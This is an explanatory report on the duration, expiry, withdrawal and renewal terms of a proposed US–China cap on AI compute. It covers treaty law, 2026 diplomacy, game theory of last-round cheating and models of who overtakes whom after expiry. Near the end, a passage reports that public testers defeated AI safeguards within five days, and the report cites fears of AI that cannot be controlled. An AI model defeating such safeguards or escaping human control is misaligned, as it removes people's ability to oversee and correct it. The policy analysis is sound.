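# Duration, expiry, renewal and withdrawal terms in a US–China cap on AI compute

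## What a compute cap would limit and how a treaty can end

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power that countries may put into artificial intelligence. The United States and China, which between them build most of the world's leading AI systems, have no such agreement. Several groups have proposed one, mostly out of fear that developers will soon build systems nobody can control. They chose to limit computing power because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can monitor research ideas.

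The drafters of a cap must decide how long it lasts and how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that these questions have received little attention because the first proposals naturally dealt with the restrictions themselves. Finke adds that some people see the lack of consensus on them as a barrier to any deal.

### Compute and the two kinds of cap

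"Compute" is the computing power used to train AI models and to run them afterwards. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. The model then runs each time someone asks it a question. Analysts measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Large runs need so many that the totals are written as powers of ten, and 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. For a whole country, counting chips is easier. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into equivalents of one well-known chip, Nvidia's H100.

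A cap can limit the compute used in any one training run or the number of chips a country has. Most of the drafting so far concerns the limit per run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task), has published a detailed example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. The coalition would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and its inspectors would monitor it. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP.

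That ban has a low threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues class both as near the frontier of 2025. Under their draft, nobody could lawfully train either model again, though people could keep using existing models.

AI would keep improving under a fixed FLOP limit, because better training methods and data let a run at the limit produce a better model each year. Finke concludes that a per-run limit would not pause AI development even if it were below what companies commonly use. The MIRI draft also restricts some research to try to address this, and it lets the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

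A limit on a country's chip stock would restrict everyday uses of AI, such as answering customers' questions, as well as the training of new models, because both need chips. The closest rule among the MIRI draft's main chip controls bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities. That rule governs where chips are kept and who monitors them, so on its own it would still let a country own millions.

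An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster might achieve half that rate per chip.

- Sixteen chips would then manage 8 × 10^15 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach 10^24.
- A cluster of 100,000 chips would manage 5 × 10^19 per second. It would pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, and in 23 days it could finish a run a hundred times larger than the ban allows.

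Under a per-run limit alone, both countries could keep buying chips for permitted uses during the treaty and would already have them when the limit ended. Under a limit on the stock of chips, a country would first have to obtain more chips, and then the buildings and electricity for them. Arms control specialists use the term "breakout time" for how long a party needs, once it stops observing a limit, to reach the capability the limit was meant to prevent. With a per-run limit alone, breakout time could be a matter of weeks.

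### Six ways a treaty can end

International law offers several exits, and they differ mainly in who has to agree.

- Expiry needs no decision by anyone. The treaty sets a term, and under a sunset clause its limits lapse on the last day unless the parties act first. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended this way in February 2026.
- Agreed termination needs everyone. The parties can end any treaty together at any time, whatever its text provides about duration.
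- Withdrawal is one party's lawful exit before the term is over, usually after a notice period. If the treaty has only two parties, it ends for both. The United States left the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, by this route in August 2019.
- Suspension means that a party stops performing its duties without leaving. The treaty survives on paper and the duties can revive. Russia announced a suspension of New START in February 2023.
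- Material breach is a serious violation by one party. It does not end the treaty by itself, but it gives the other side a legal ground for ending or suspending it.
- Replacement happens when the same parties conclude a later treaty that takes over the subject, as New START did with the Moscow Treaty of 2002.

The list does not include achieving the treaty's goal. Finke reviewed a set of treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit provisions mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the goal is reached. This is awkward for a compute cap, since most of its advocates want it to last only until AI is safe to build. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

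A numerical limit can also end without a legal exit if the parties raise it so far that it no longer restricts anyone. Finke treats this as equivalent to termination. He expects gradual increases and calls the trigger for each one a relaxation condition.

### What the law provides when the treaty is silent

If a treaty has no exit rules, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies them. China joined the Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. The State Department still accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. In a dispute over leaving a compute cap, lawyers on both sides would probably use the Convention's rules to frame their arguments.

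Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on ending or leaving. It presumes that a party may not withdraw unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice. Alliances are the standard example of a treaty whose nature implies this right, and boundary treaties of one whose nature does not. A compute cap does not closely resemble either, so each government would argue for the comparison that supported its position.

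Article 60 defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A secret training run at ten times the limit would surely qualify. A late declaration of one small data centre probably would not, and most real disputes would fall between the two. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may terminate or suspend the agreement. In a treaty with many members, such as the coalition MIRI proposes, the other parties can terminate only by unanimous agreement. A single party may still suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position. The drafters wrote this rule with disarmament treaties in mind.

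The last ground is a fundamental change of circumstances, under Article 62. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. A state cannot plead a change caused by its own breach. Finke suggests that the ground might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. This plea is doubtful, because Scher and colleagues warn that a US–China deal without global enforcement would let the next competitor catch up, likely within a couple of years, and a government would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen a change described in a published warning. Fast technical progress is an even weaker plea, since the parties would have agreed to a cap because they expected such progress.

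Hungary made nearly all of these arguments in 1992, when it declared an end to a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. The treaty had no exit clause. Hungary cited a breach by the other side, changed circumstances and new knowledge about environmental harm, among other grounds. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the treaty was still in force. The judges found that the growth in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. The same reasoning would apply to a government that wanted to leave a compute cap with no exit clause because it had learned something new about AI.

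No court could make the US or China switch off a data centre. Finke assumes, as the pessimistic case, that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and he argues that they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. That seems right. If a cap had no withdrawal clause, a determined government could still leave, but its departure would be a breach and the other side would have no notice period in which to prepare.

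### Where US–China talks stand in December 2026

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about accidents. They have agreed on nothing that limits compute.

The United States and China had little earlier diplomacy on AI to build on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima later that year that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

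Pressure for something larger grew during 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter did not specify how to do this. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to take up the idea in September, but warned against expecting a treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank saw a little hope even in this objection, because it depends on what China would do and Chinese cooperation might change it.

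Officials held a first AI dialogue that month as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its fact sheet did not specify what counts as an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said the dialogue must not drift toward global governance. MIRI's draft would create a treaty body with power over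 American training runs, and it is hard to see how such a body could overcome that objection.

China was not asking for a compute limit either. Before the November talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, set out three realistic subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: how to grade AI risks; which incidents to report, how quickly, and what follows if one side fails to report; and a fuller voice for China and other countries in the discussion. Bessent expected shared testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

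Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. A longer Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither Chinese account mentions military decisions, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by the end of the month neither government had explained how the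 understanding would work.

The United States limits China's compute unilaterally, through export controls. Bessent told reporters that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The presidents should meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects the tariff truce to be discussed.

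A compute cap is still hypothetical, so negotiators have time to consider how it would end before they argue over its start. The United States has better chips today and China is trying to build its own supply, so an exit that suits one country may well hurt the other. Who would gain from each way of ending a cap?

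## Working out who gains from an end date

Expiry is the easiest of these exits to analyse because both governments know the date in advance. Who gains depends mainly on how much compute each country has on that date and how fast each can add more. In general, the country that can add compute faster gains, and how soon it does so depends on the gap between the two countries' stocks.

### How soon one country overtakes the other

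Let S be a country's stock of compute on the expiry date and r the amount it adds in each year afterwards. If the United States starts ahead, its lead is S_US − S_CN. China closes that lead each year by the difference between the two rates, so it draws level after

t = (S_US − S_CN) / (r_CN − r_US) years

as long as it builds faster. The table applies this to invented figures. A unit could be a million H100-equivalents, but only the proportions matter.

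| Situation at expiry | US stock | Chinese stock | US rate | Chinese rate | China overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China builds faster | 10 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 years |
| China has prepared sites, power and stored chips | 10 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 1 year |
| The US restarts a year late | 10 | 4 | 0, then 3 | 5 | 1.5 years |
| China has prepared and the US restarts late | 10 | 4 | 0, then 3 | 9 | 8 months |
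| The US builds faster | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | never |
| Stocks are equal and China builds faster | 10 | 10 | 3 | 5 | at once |

If China spends the last year of the term putting up data centre buildings, connecting them to the grid and storing chips, the American lead shrinks from three years to one. A limit on training runs would allow all of this, and a limit on the stock of chips would restrict only the stored chips.

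A late American restart works like a smaller lead. During the year of delay, China rises from 4 to 9 while the United States stays at 10, and China then needs six months to close the remaining gap of one unit. The delay could have ordinary causes, since American companies would have to raise money, order chips and sign power contracts again.

Expiry favours the United States if it builds faster, but the advantage is limited because its relative lead can still shrink. If the United States adds 6 units a year and China adds 5, their stocks would grow from 10 and 4 to 40 and 29 after five years. The American lead would grow from 6 units to 11, but would fall from 2.5 times China's compute to less than 1.4 times. The ratio probably matters more for AI than the difference in units. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause between two rival AI powers, assumes that a lab needs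 four times the research compute to go twice as fast.

The treaty's terms help determine how much compute each country has when it expires. Suppose a cap allowed each country 10 units. China, starting at 4 and adding 5 a year, would reach the cap in about 14 months, so any longer treaty would expire with equal stocks. A cap that froze each country at its starting level would keep the United States at 10 and China at 4. A third possibility is Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* for the two governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, compute built after the deal would be destroyed if the deal broke down, which would return both stocks roughly to their starting levels.

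Expiry can also be blamed for something that would have happened anyway, so the right comparison for either government is with its position if there had never been a cap. Suppose the United States has a stock of 10 and adds 3 a year, while China has 4 and adds 5. Without a treaty, China would catch up in three years, and a five-year freeze would postpone that to year eight. If the United States were instead the faster builder, adding 6 a year to China's 5, the same freeze would hold its lead at 6 when it could have grown to 11.

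### Why a known last round invites cheating

An end date also affects what governments do before it arrives. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Here, each term of the treaty is one round. If both countries comply with the cap, each scores 3 points. If both cheat, each scores 1. If only one cheats, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each country scores more by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both score more if both comply than if both cheat.

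Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each government would respond to a violation by abandoning the cap for good. A government that cheats then gains 2 in the current round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Let w be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. The later losses add up to 2w + 2w² + 2w³ and so on, or 2w / (1 − w). They equal or exceed the gain if w is at least 0.5.

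The weight a government gives the next term reflects both its impatience and the risk that there will be no next term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, it makes little mathematical difference which of the two lowers the weight, so one can multiply the discount for impatience by the chance of renewal. If a government values the next term at 0.9 of the present one, the chance of renewal must be at least 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. Two governments that put the chance at 50% would fall short of this.

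If both sides know that a term is the last, complying cannot lead to renewal, so both cheat. Both can foresee this in the term before, when complying cannot secure later cooperation, so they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier term, back to the day the agreement is signed. Game theorists call this backward induction.

The argument still applies when the exact number of terms is left open, if everyone knows the maximum. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that the parties could extend by two years, which makes seven years the limit unless they agree on conditions for relaxing the cap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Becker and Cudd, reports that the argument applies even without a maximum if both players can foresee a round after which the chance of continuing becomes and stays too low. In the example above, that would be the first term from which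 both governments expected the chance of renewal to stay below 0.56.

### How much of this would happen in practice

Taken literally, backward induction implies that no fixed-term arms treaty should work, even for a day. Game theorists have known for decades that this conclusion is too strong, but they disagree about why.

The best-known answer is that a small doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, suppose that one player sees a small chance that the other follows "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Even a selfish opponent then has a reason to imitate tit for tat, because its first unprovoked violation would reveal that it is selfish and end the cooperation. Both sides therefore cooperate until near the end. However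 long the game is, the number of rounds with any cheating stays below a limit set by the size of the doubt.

That ceiling can be high. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 10% chance of tit for tat, the formula guarantees cooperation only while more than 63 rounds remain, and only in the equilibria that are best for both players. A round is the time one side needs to detect a violation and respond, so one treaty term can contain many rounds. If inspectors could do that in a month, a five-year term would contain 60. With a 50% chance of tit for tat, the formula would then guarantee cooperation for the first 45 months. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation might well last longer. Faster inspection therefore provides some of the benefit people usually expect from a longer term, because it fits more rounds into the same period.

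Each government might instead be unsure what the other wants, and think it may sincerely prefer mutual restraint to cheating. Kreps and colleagues find that this kind of doubt can support cooperation only if both sides have it, and that cooperation is even then only one of several possible outcomes. Bessent's remark in September that the Chinese won't pause suggests that Washington currently sees little chance that Beijing prefers restraint.

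Uncertainty about the length of the game also helps players cooperate. The mathematician Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that cooperation is possible if the number of rounds falls even very slightly short of common knowledge. A treaty that the parties may renew any number of times creates some of this uncertainty, and much more than a treaty that allows only one extension.

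*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) has a more optimistic result, that three rounds are enough with these payoffs. The result depends on assuming that a player follows one policy with the same probability throughout, so nobody can save a violation for the last round. Governments can save one, so this reply is weak when applied to a treaty.

People in laboratory experiments cooperate far more than backward induction predicts, but the end of the game still affects their behaviour. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reported a new one. In two-round games, almost nobody cooperated in the first round. In games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation rose as players gained experience. When the number of rounds changed but the value of cooperation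 stayed constant, first-round cooperation hardly changed. Long games seem to help because players have more to lose, and a treaty could achieve the same by making compliance more valuable in each year. But players also began to cheat earlier as they gained experience.

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, followed 94 people through as many as 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The payoffs for cheating, cooperating and mutual defection differed by the same amounts as in the example here. More than 80% of players cooperated in the first round on the first day. Cooperation collapsed in the final rounds of each game and recovered when the next game began. For about a week, cheating started progressively earlier in the games. This shift then stopped because roughly 40% of the players never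 cheated first, even though this cost them money. The players were strangers who earned about $4.50 a session and changed partners after every game, so they are poor stand-ins for governments. Still, a drafter should plan for cooperation that holds at first and breaks down near the end.

Washington and Beijing also deal with each other on trade, Taiwan and much else, and those dealings would continue after a cap expired. Violating the cap in its final year could hurt a government in those dealings, even with no chance of renewal. Finke relies on this reputational motive, but it fails if the violation is decisive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a race whose winner attains a secure, dominant position, and such a winner would have little to fear from later dealings. The paper therefore ranks agreements by how much the first country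 to defect would improve its chance of winning.

Everything so far assumes that governments want to cheat if they can get away with it, but whether they do depends on how dangerous they think AI is. In Gan's illustrative game, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5 and an open race 1. With those payoffs, the required weight on the next round falls from 0.5 to about 0.32, and the required chance of renewal falls from 0.56 to about 0.35. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country advances alone. If that chance were above 34% and the other figures stayed the same, a secret advance would be worth less than mutual restraint. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate, even in the last round, if it trusts the other to do so. An end date does little harm in such a game, but a loss of trust does a lot.

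Timing may discourage a last-minute violation too. A secret programme needs months to overtake a rival that has stopped, so one that starts too late will still be behind when the rival restarts on schedule. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, any programme that starts after about month 32 is too late. Lawful preparation doesn't have this drawback, because its benefits come only after the cap ends. Finke warns that developers who were confident the agreement would lapse could spend its last months getting ready. The last-round problem under a compute cap would therefore probably appear more as stockpiling than as secret training, and stockpiling is what reduced three years to one in the table.

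### What the formula leaves out

The overtaking formula covers only compute, and a country can fall behind in compute without falling behind in AI. Some of the missing factors can be included by adjusting S and r.

Better algorithms act like extra chips. Suppose Chinese developers finished the term with training methods that needed half as much compute as American ones. China's 4 units would do the work of 8, and the 5 it adds each year would do the work of 10, so it would overtake the United States in less than four months instead of three years. If American developers made the same improvement, overtaking would again take three years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past innovations researchers could still have developed under various caps, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.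 Scher and colleagues would permit monitored medium-sized runs partly to track this progress.

In an extreme version raised in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader predicted that researchers would find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another pointed out that if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. The stocks and the end date would then matter little.

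Chip quality can work in America's favour. If each new Chinese chip did only 60% of the work of an American one, China's nominal rate of 5 would be an effective rate of 3, equal to the American rate, and the gap would never close. Improvements in quality also limit how long an old lead lasts. If chip design kept improving during a ten-year freeze, both countries' stocks would be obsolete by the end, and the country with the better factories would take the lead soon after the freeze ended.

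Compute outside the cap changes the starting gap. Two undeclared units of Chinese compute would cut the American lead from 6 units to 4 and the wait from three years to two. Data centres in countries that had not signed would also add to the compute of whichever side could use them.

The knowledge each side gains from the other is harder to quantify and may matter more. Gan models a follower six months behind the leader that gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas spreading out of the leading country. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate at which ideas spread would add 2.9 months to that, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add only 1.3. Under Plan A, frontier training centres would publish their architectures and training methods, which should make cheating easier to spot but would also give the follower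 much of what it lacks. But a follower that depends on copying would struggle to overtake the leader. In Gan's baseline, the leader would keep its lead indefinitely by using just under 1% of its compute for capability research. Inspections would also show the leader how quickly its rival can actually build.

The balance can also shift during the term, before the formula starts to apply. Gan supposes that both countries freeze their best models but keep adding chips, as a limit on training runs would allow. A follower that secretly broke the freeze on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. The leader would therefore have less time to notice and respond the longer the deal ran, and would have to monitor the follower more closely. At Gan's assumed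 costs, that monitoring becomes too expensive to justify the deal after about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. A limit on each country's total chips would remove most of the effect, because the follower could no longer add chips to use in a secret programme.

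### The view from Washington and from Beijing

Neither government has asked for a compute cap, so one can only infer how long each would want it to last. As a rough rule, the formula implies that a government that expects to build faster should want a short term, and one that expects to build more slowly a long term.

Americans mostly accept that the United States is ahead now, but they disagree about which of these describes it. Kyle Chan, a China analyst, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models trail by several months or more, and Finke puts the gap at about seven months. Anthropic argues that America's main task is to avoid squandering this advantage, and in particular to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Someone who agrees, and who expects the lead to grow, would accept a short cap at most, because each additional year under it would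 give up ground the United States could have gained. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues instead that export controls have slowed China but only postpone the day when it has very powerful AI. If that is right, the American lead will shrink over time, and a long freeze would protect it better than a short one.

A short term has drawbacks for Washington even on the first view. It brings the next expiry closer, and with it the Chinese preparation that Americans fear. If the prospect of renewal is why both sides comply, a short term also requires them to believe, each time expiry approaches, that renewal is likely.

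For Beijing, the kind of limit probably matters more than how long it lasts. Chan describes China's policymakers as more interested in spreading AI through industry, medicine and government than in reaching human-level general AI. A limit on very large training runs would barely affect such a programme, even over a long term, but a limit on total chips would hurt it directly. If that limit also froze the stocks at 10 and 4, a long term would lock in China's disadvantage by treaty. The commentator Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks that Beijing would see any deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment enforced by technology. Beijing might tolerate an unequal freeze for two or three years while its chip industry matured, since the cap would end at about the time China could build quickly. A long term would be much more attractive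 to Beijing if the ceilings were equal, because China could catch up under the treaty's protection while the American stock stayed the same. Friedman argues that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing are also the ones most likely to make Washington refuse.

A cap with no end date has no known last round, which is its main attraction for anyone worried about backward induction. If either party can withdraw, the future is still uncertain, and the 0.56 threshold applies to the chance that the cap survives another round instead of the chance of renewal. A permanent cap also makes the opening allocation much more important, because Washington would give up any future lead beyond the one written into the treaty and Beijing would give up the hope of overtaking. Finke expects governments to change their assessment of AI faster than in most other fields, and therefore to want a plausible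 way out. Under a limit on training runs alone, Gan's shrinking warning time would be another argument against permanence, unless monitoring became cheaper over time.

The two governments could still agree on a length, and would find it easier if they disagreed about which country would build faster after the cap expired. Both could accept a short term if each expected to be the faster builder, and both would want a long one if each feared being the slower. If they agree on which country would build faster, that country will want the cap to end soon and the other will not.

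## Choosing how long the cap lasts

Drafters can set the length of a compute cap in four main ways.

- **A short fixed term**, of perhaps two to five years, commits each government to the least. If the cap turns out to favour the other side, or the drafters picked a bad threshold, the mistake lasts only until the term ends.
- **A long fixed term**, of ten or fifteen years, gives safety researchers more time and companies a steadier basis for planning. It also means fewer expiry dates, and so fewer periods in which developers stockpile for the day after.
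- **No end date, with periodic reviews**, means that the cap continues unless somebody acts. A government that wants to leave has to announce it and can't simply wait.
- **An end tied to a condition** keeps the cap in place for as long as the danger lasts, at least in principle. Neither side can gain by running out the clock, but both have to agree on what the condition is and whether developers have met it.

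### What earlier treaties chose

American negotiators and their Soviet and Russian counterparts used both fixed and unlimited terms for their nuclear treaties.

| Treaty | Length in the text | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 5 years | 1972–1977 | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 1972–2002 | The US withdrew |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | 1988–2019 | The US withdrew |
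| START I | 15 years, with 5-year extensions possible | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 more | 2011–2026 | Expired after the full extension |

In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze each country's missile launchers at roughly existing levels. It was to last five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers, but it was easier for Washington to accept because it was temporary. Beijing might likewise find an unequal freeze on chips easier to accept if it were temporary.

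The treaties without an end date each lasted about thirty years, twice as long as any treaty that had one. Five treaties between the same rivals are too few to show that unlimited treaties last longer, and their subjects differed too. SALT I, START I and New START limited the numbers of weapons that both sides kept and modernised. The INF Treaty banned a class of missile outright, so unlike a compute cap, it had no ceiling that could go out of date.

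Finke surveyed a wider group of agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is relevant because it set numerical limits on the size and guns of warships not yet built. It bound its members for about 14 years and would then continue until two years after one of them gave notice. Japan gave notice at the first opportunity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. The treaties banning biological and nuclear weapons have unlimited duration, and the climate and ozone agreements have no end date but let members withdraw after the first three or four years. Drafters of a compute cap could therefore find a precedent for almost any length.

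### Limited terms as insurance against uncertainty

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied how governments choose how long their agreements last, using a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series that covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. According to her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), most have a fixed term, including over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. This is surprising if one thinks that governments show commitment by binding themselves permanently.

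Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains fixed terms as a kind of insurance. A government that fears later events will change who benefits from an agreement might refuse a permanent deal but accept a short one, because it would have to bear a bad outcome only until the term ended. The theory predicts more fixed terms where uncertainty is greater and governments are more averse to risk, and fewer where this protection has greater drawbacks. The data supported all three predictions. To keep the test fair, separate teams coded the problem each agreement had to solve and the provisions it contained.

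The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) argues that the dispute over quotas would have been intractable without a limited term. Each side could accept the first allocation because it would soon negotiate another. The members revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. A limit on national chip stocks would cause much the same dispute, with the United States in Brazil's position and China in the African producers' position.

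Limited terms also seem to speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. Part of the difference may be that agreements without an end date cover harder subjects, but governments plausibly also bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* adds that a state expecting to grow stronger makes a concession by accepting provisions that make leaving difficult. The faster builder, which would normally want a short cap, might therefore accept a longer one if it could leave easily.

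A compute cap would easily count as uncertain under Koremenos's definition, because shocks could substantially change who gains from it and nobody could be sure how it would work in practice. Either condition is enough. In a 2009 working paper on the first 145 agreements, coders found this kind of uncertainty in 68% of the security agreements, so governments often sign them despite it.

A short term protects a government from being stuck in a bad deal, but this protection works less well for AI than for coffee. Brazil lost market share gradually and could argue for better terms at each renegotiation. If one country built superintelligence soon after a cap expired, there might be no next renegotiation. A short term also exposes both governments sooner to whatever happens when the cap ends.

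Another difficulty is how much the parties would learn during the cap. In Koremenos's earlier model, from *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the parties gradually learn how an agreement divides the gains, and then renegotiate. Under a limit on training runs, the US and China would learn how well inspections work and how quickly each side can make chips. They would learn much less about what larger AI models can do, because nobody would be training any. Koremenos's model also includes "noise", changes in outcomes that have nothing to do with the agreement, which makes renegotiation less useful. There would be plenty of noise under a compute cap. If China narrowed the gap with the US, Washington could blame the cap, leaks, smuggled chips or better Chinese engineering.

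Koremenos's theory is therefore a good argument for letting the parties revise a cap often, but a weaker one for letting the whole cap lapse, because governments can revise a threshold even if the cap has no expiry date.

### Finke's proposal: five years to agree on the conditions

Finke considers when the parties should relax a limit on training runs, assuming that the NATO countries and China have signed it and that none of them can switch off another's chips. The paper sets out four criteria for a good relaxation condition:

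- Accuracy: the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies are trying hard to satisfy it on paper.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke suggests the same order of importance, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The ratings below are qualitative judgements.

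| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
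| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed time limit does badly on the most important criterion because a date has no connection to how dangerous AI is. Finke adds that an expiry date gives interest groups a date to organise their lobbying around. An incident count is easy to verify, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage a few incidents. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A global development project would let governments balance progress against safety, but if the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in force by staying out.

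Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but nobody knows how to define that progress. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the cap, but governments might not share the council's tolerance for risk. A technical test would be more concrete, though its result can depend on how hard people try to break the system. Finke describes safeguards that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them defeating all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

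Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would start with a five-year term, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A country could also leave early over extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

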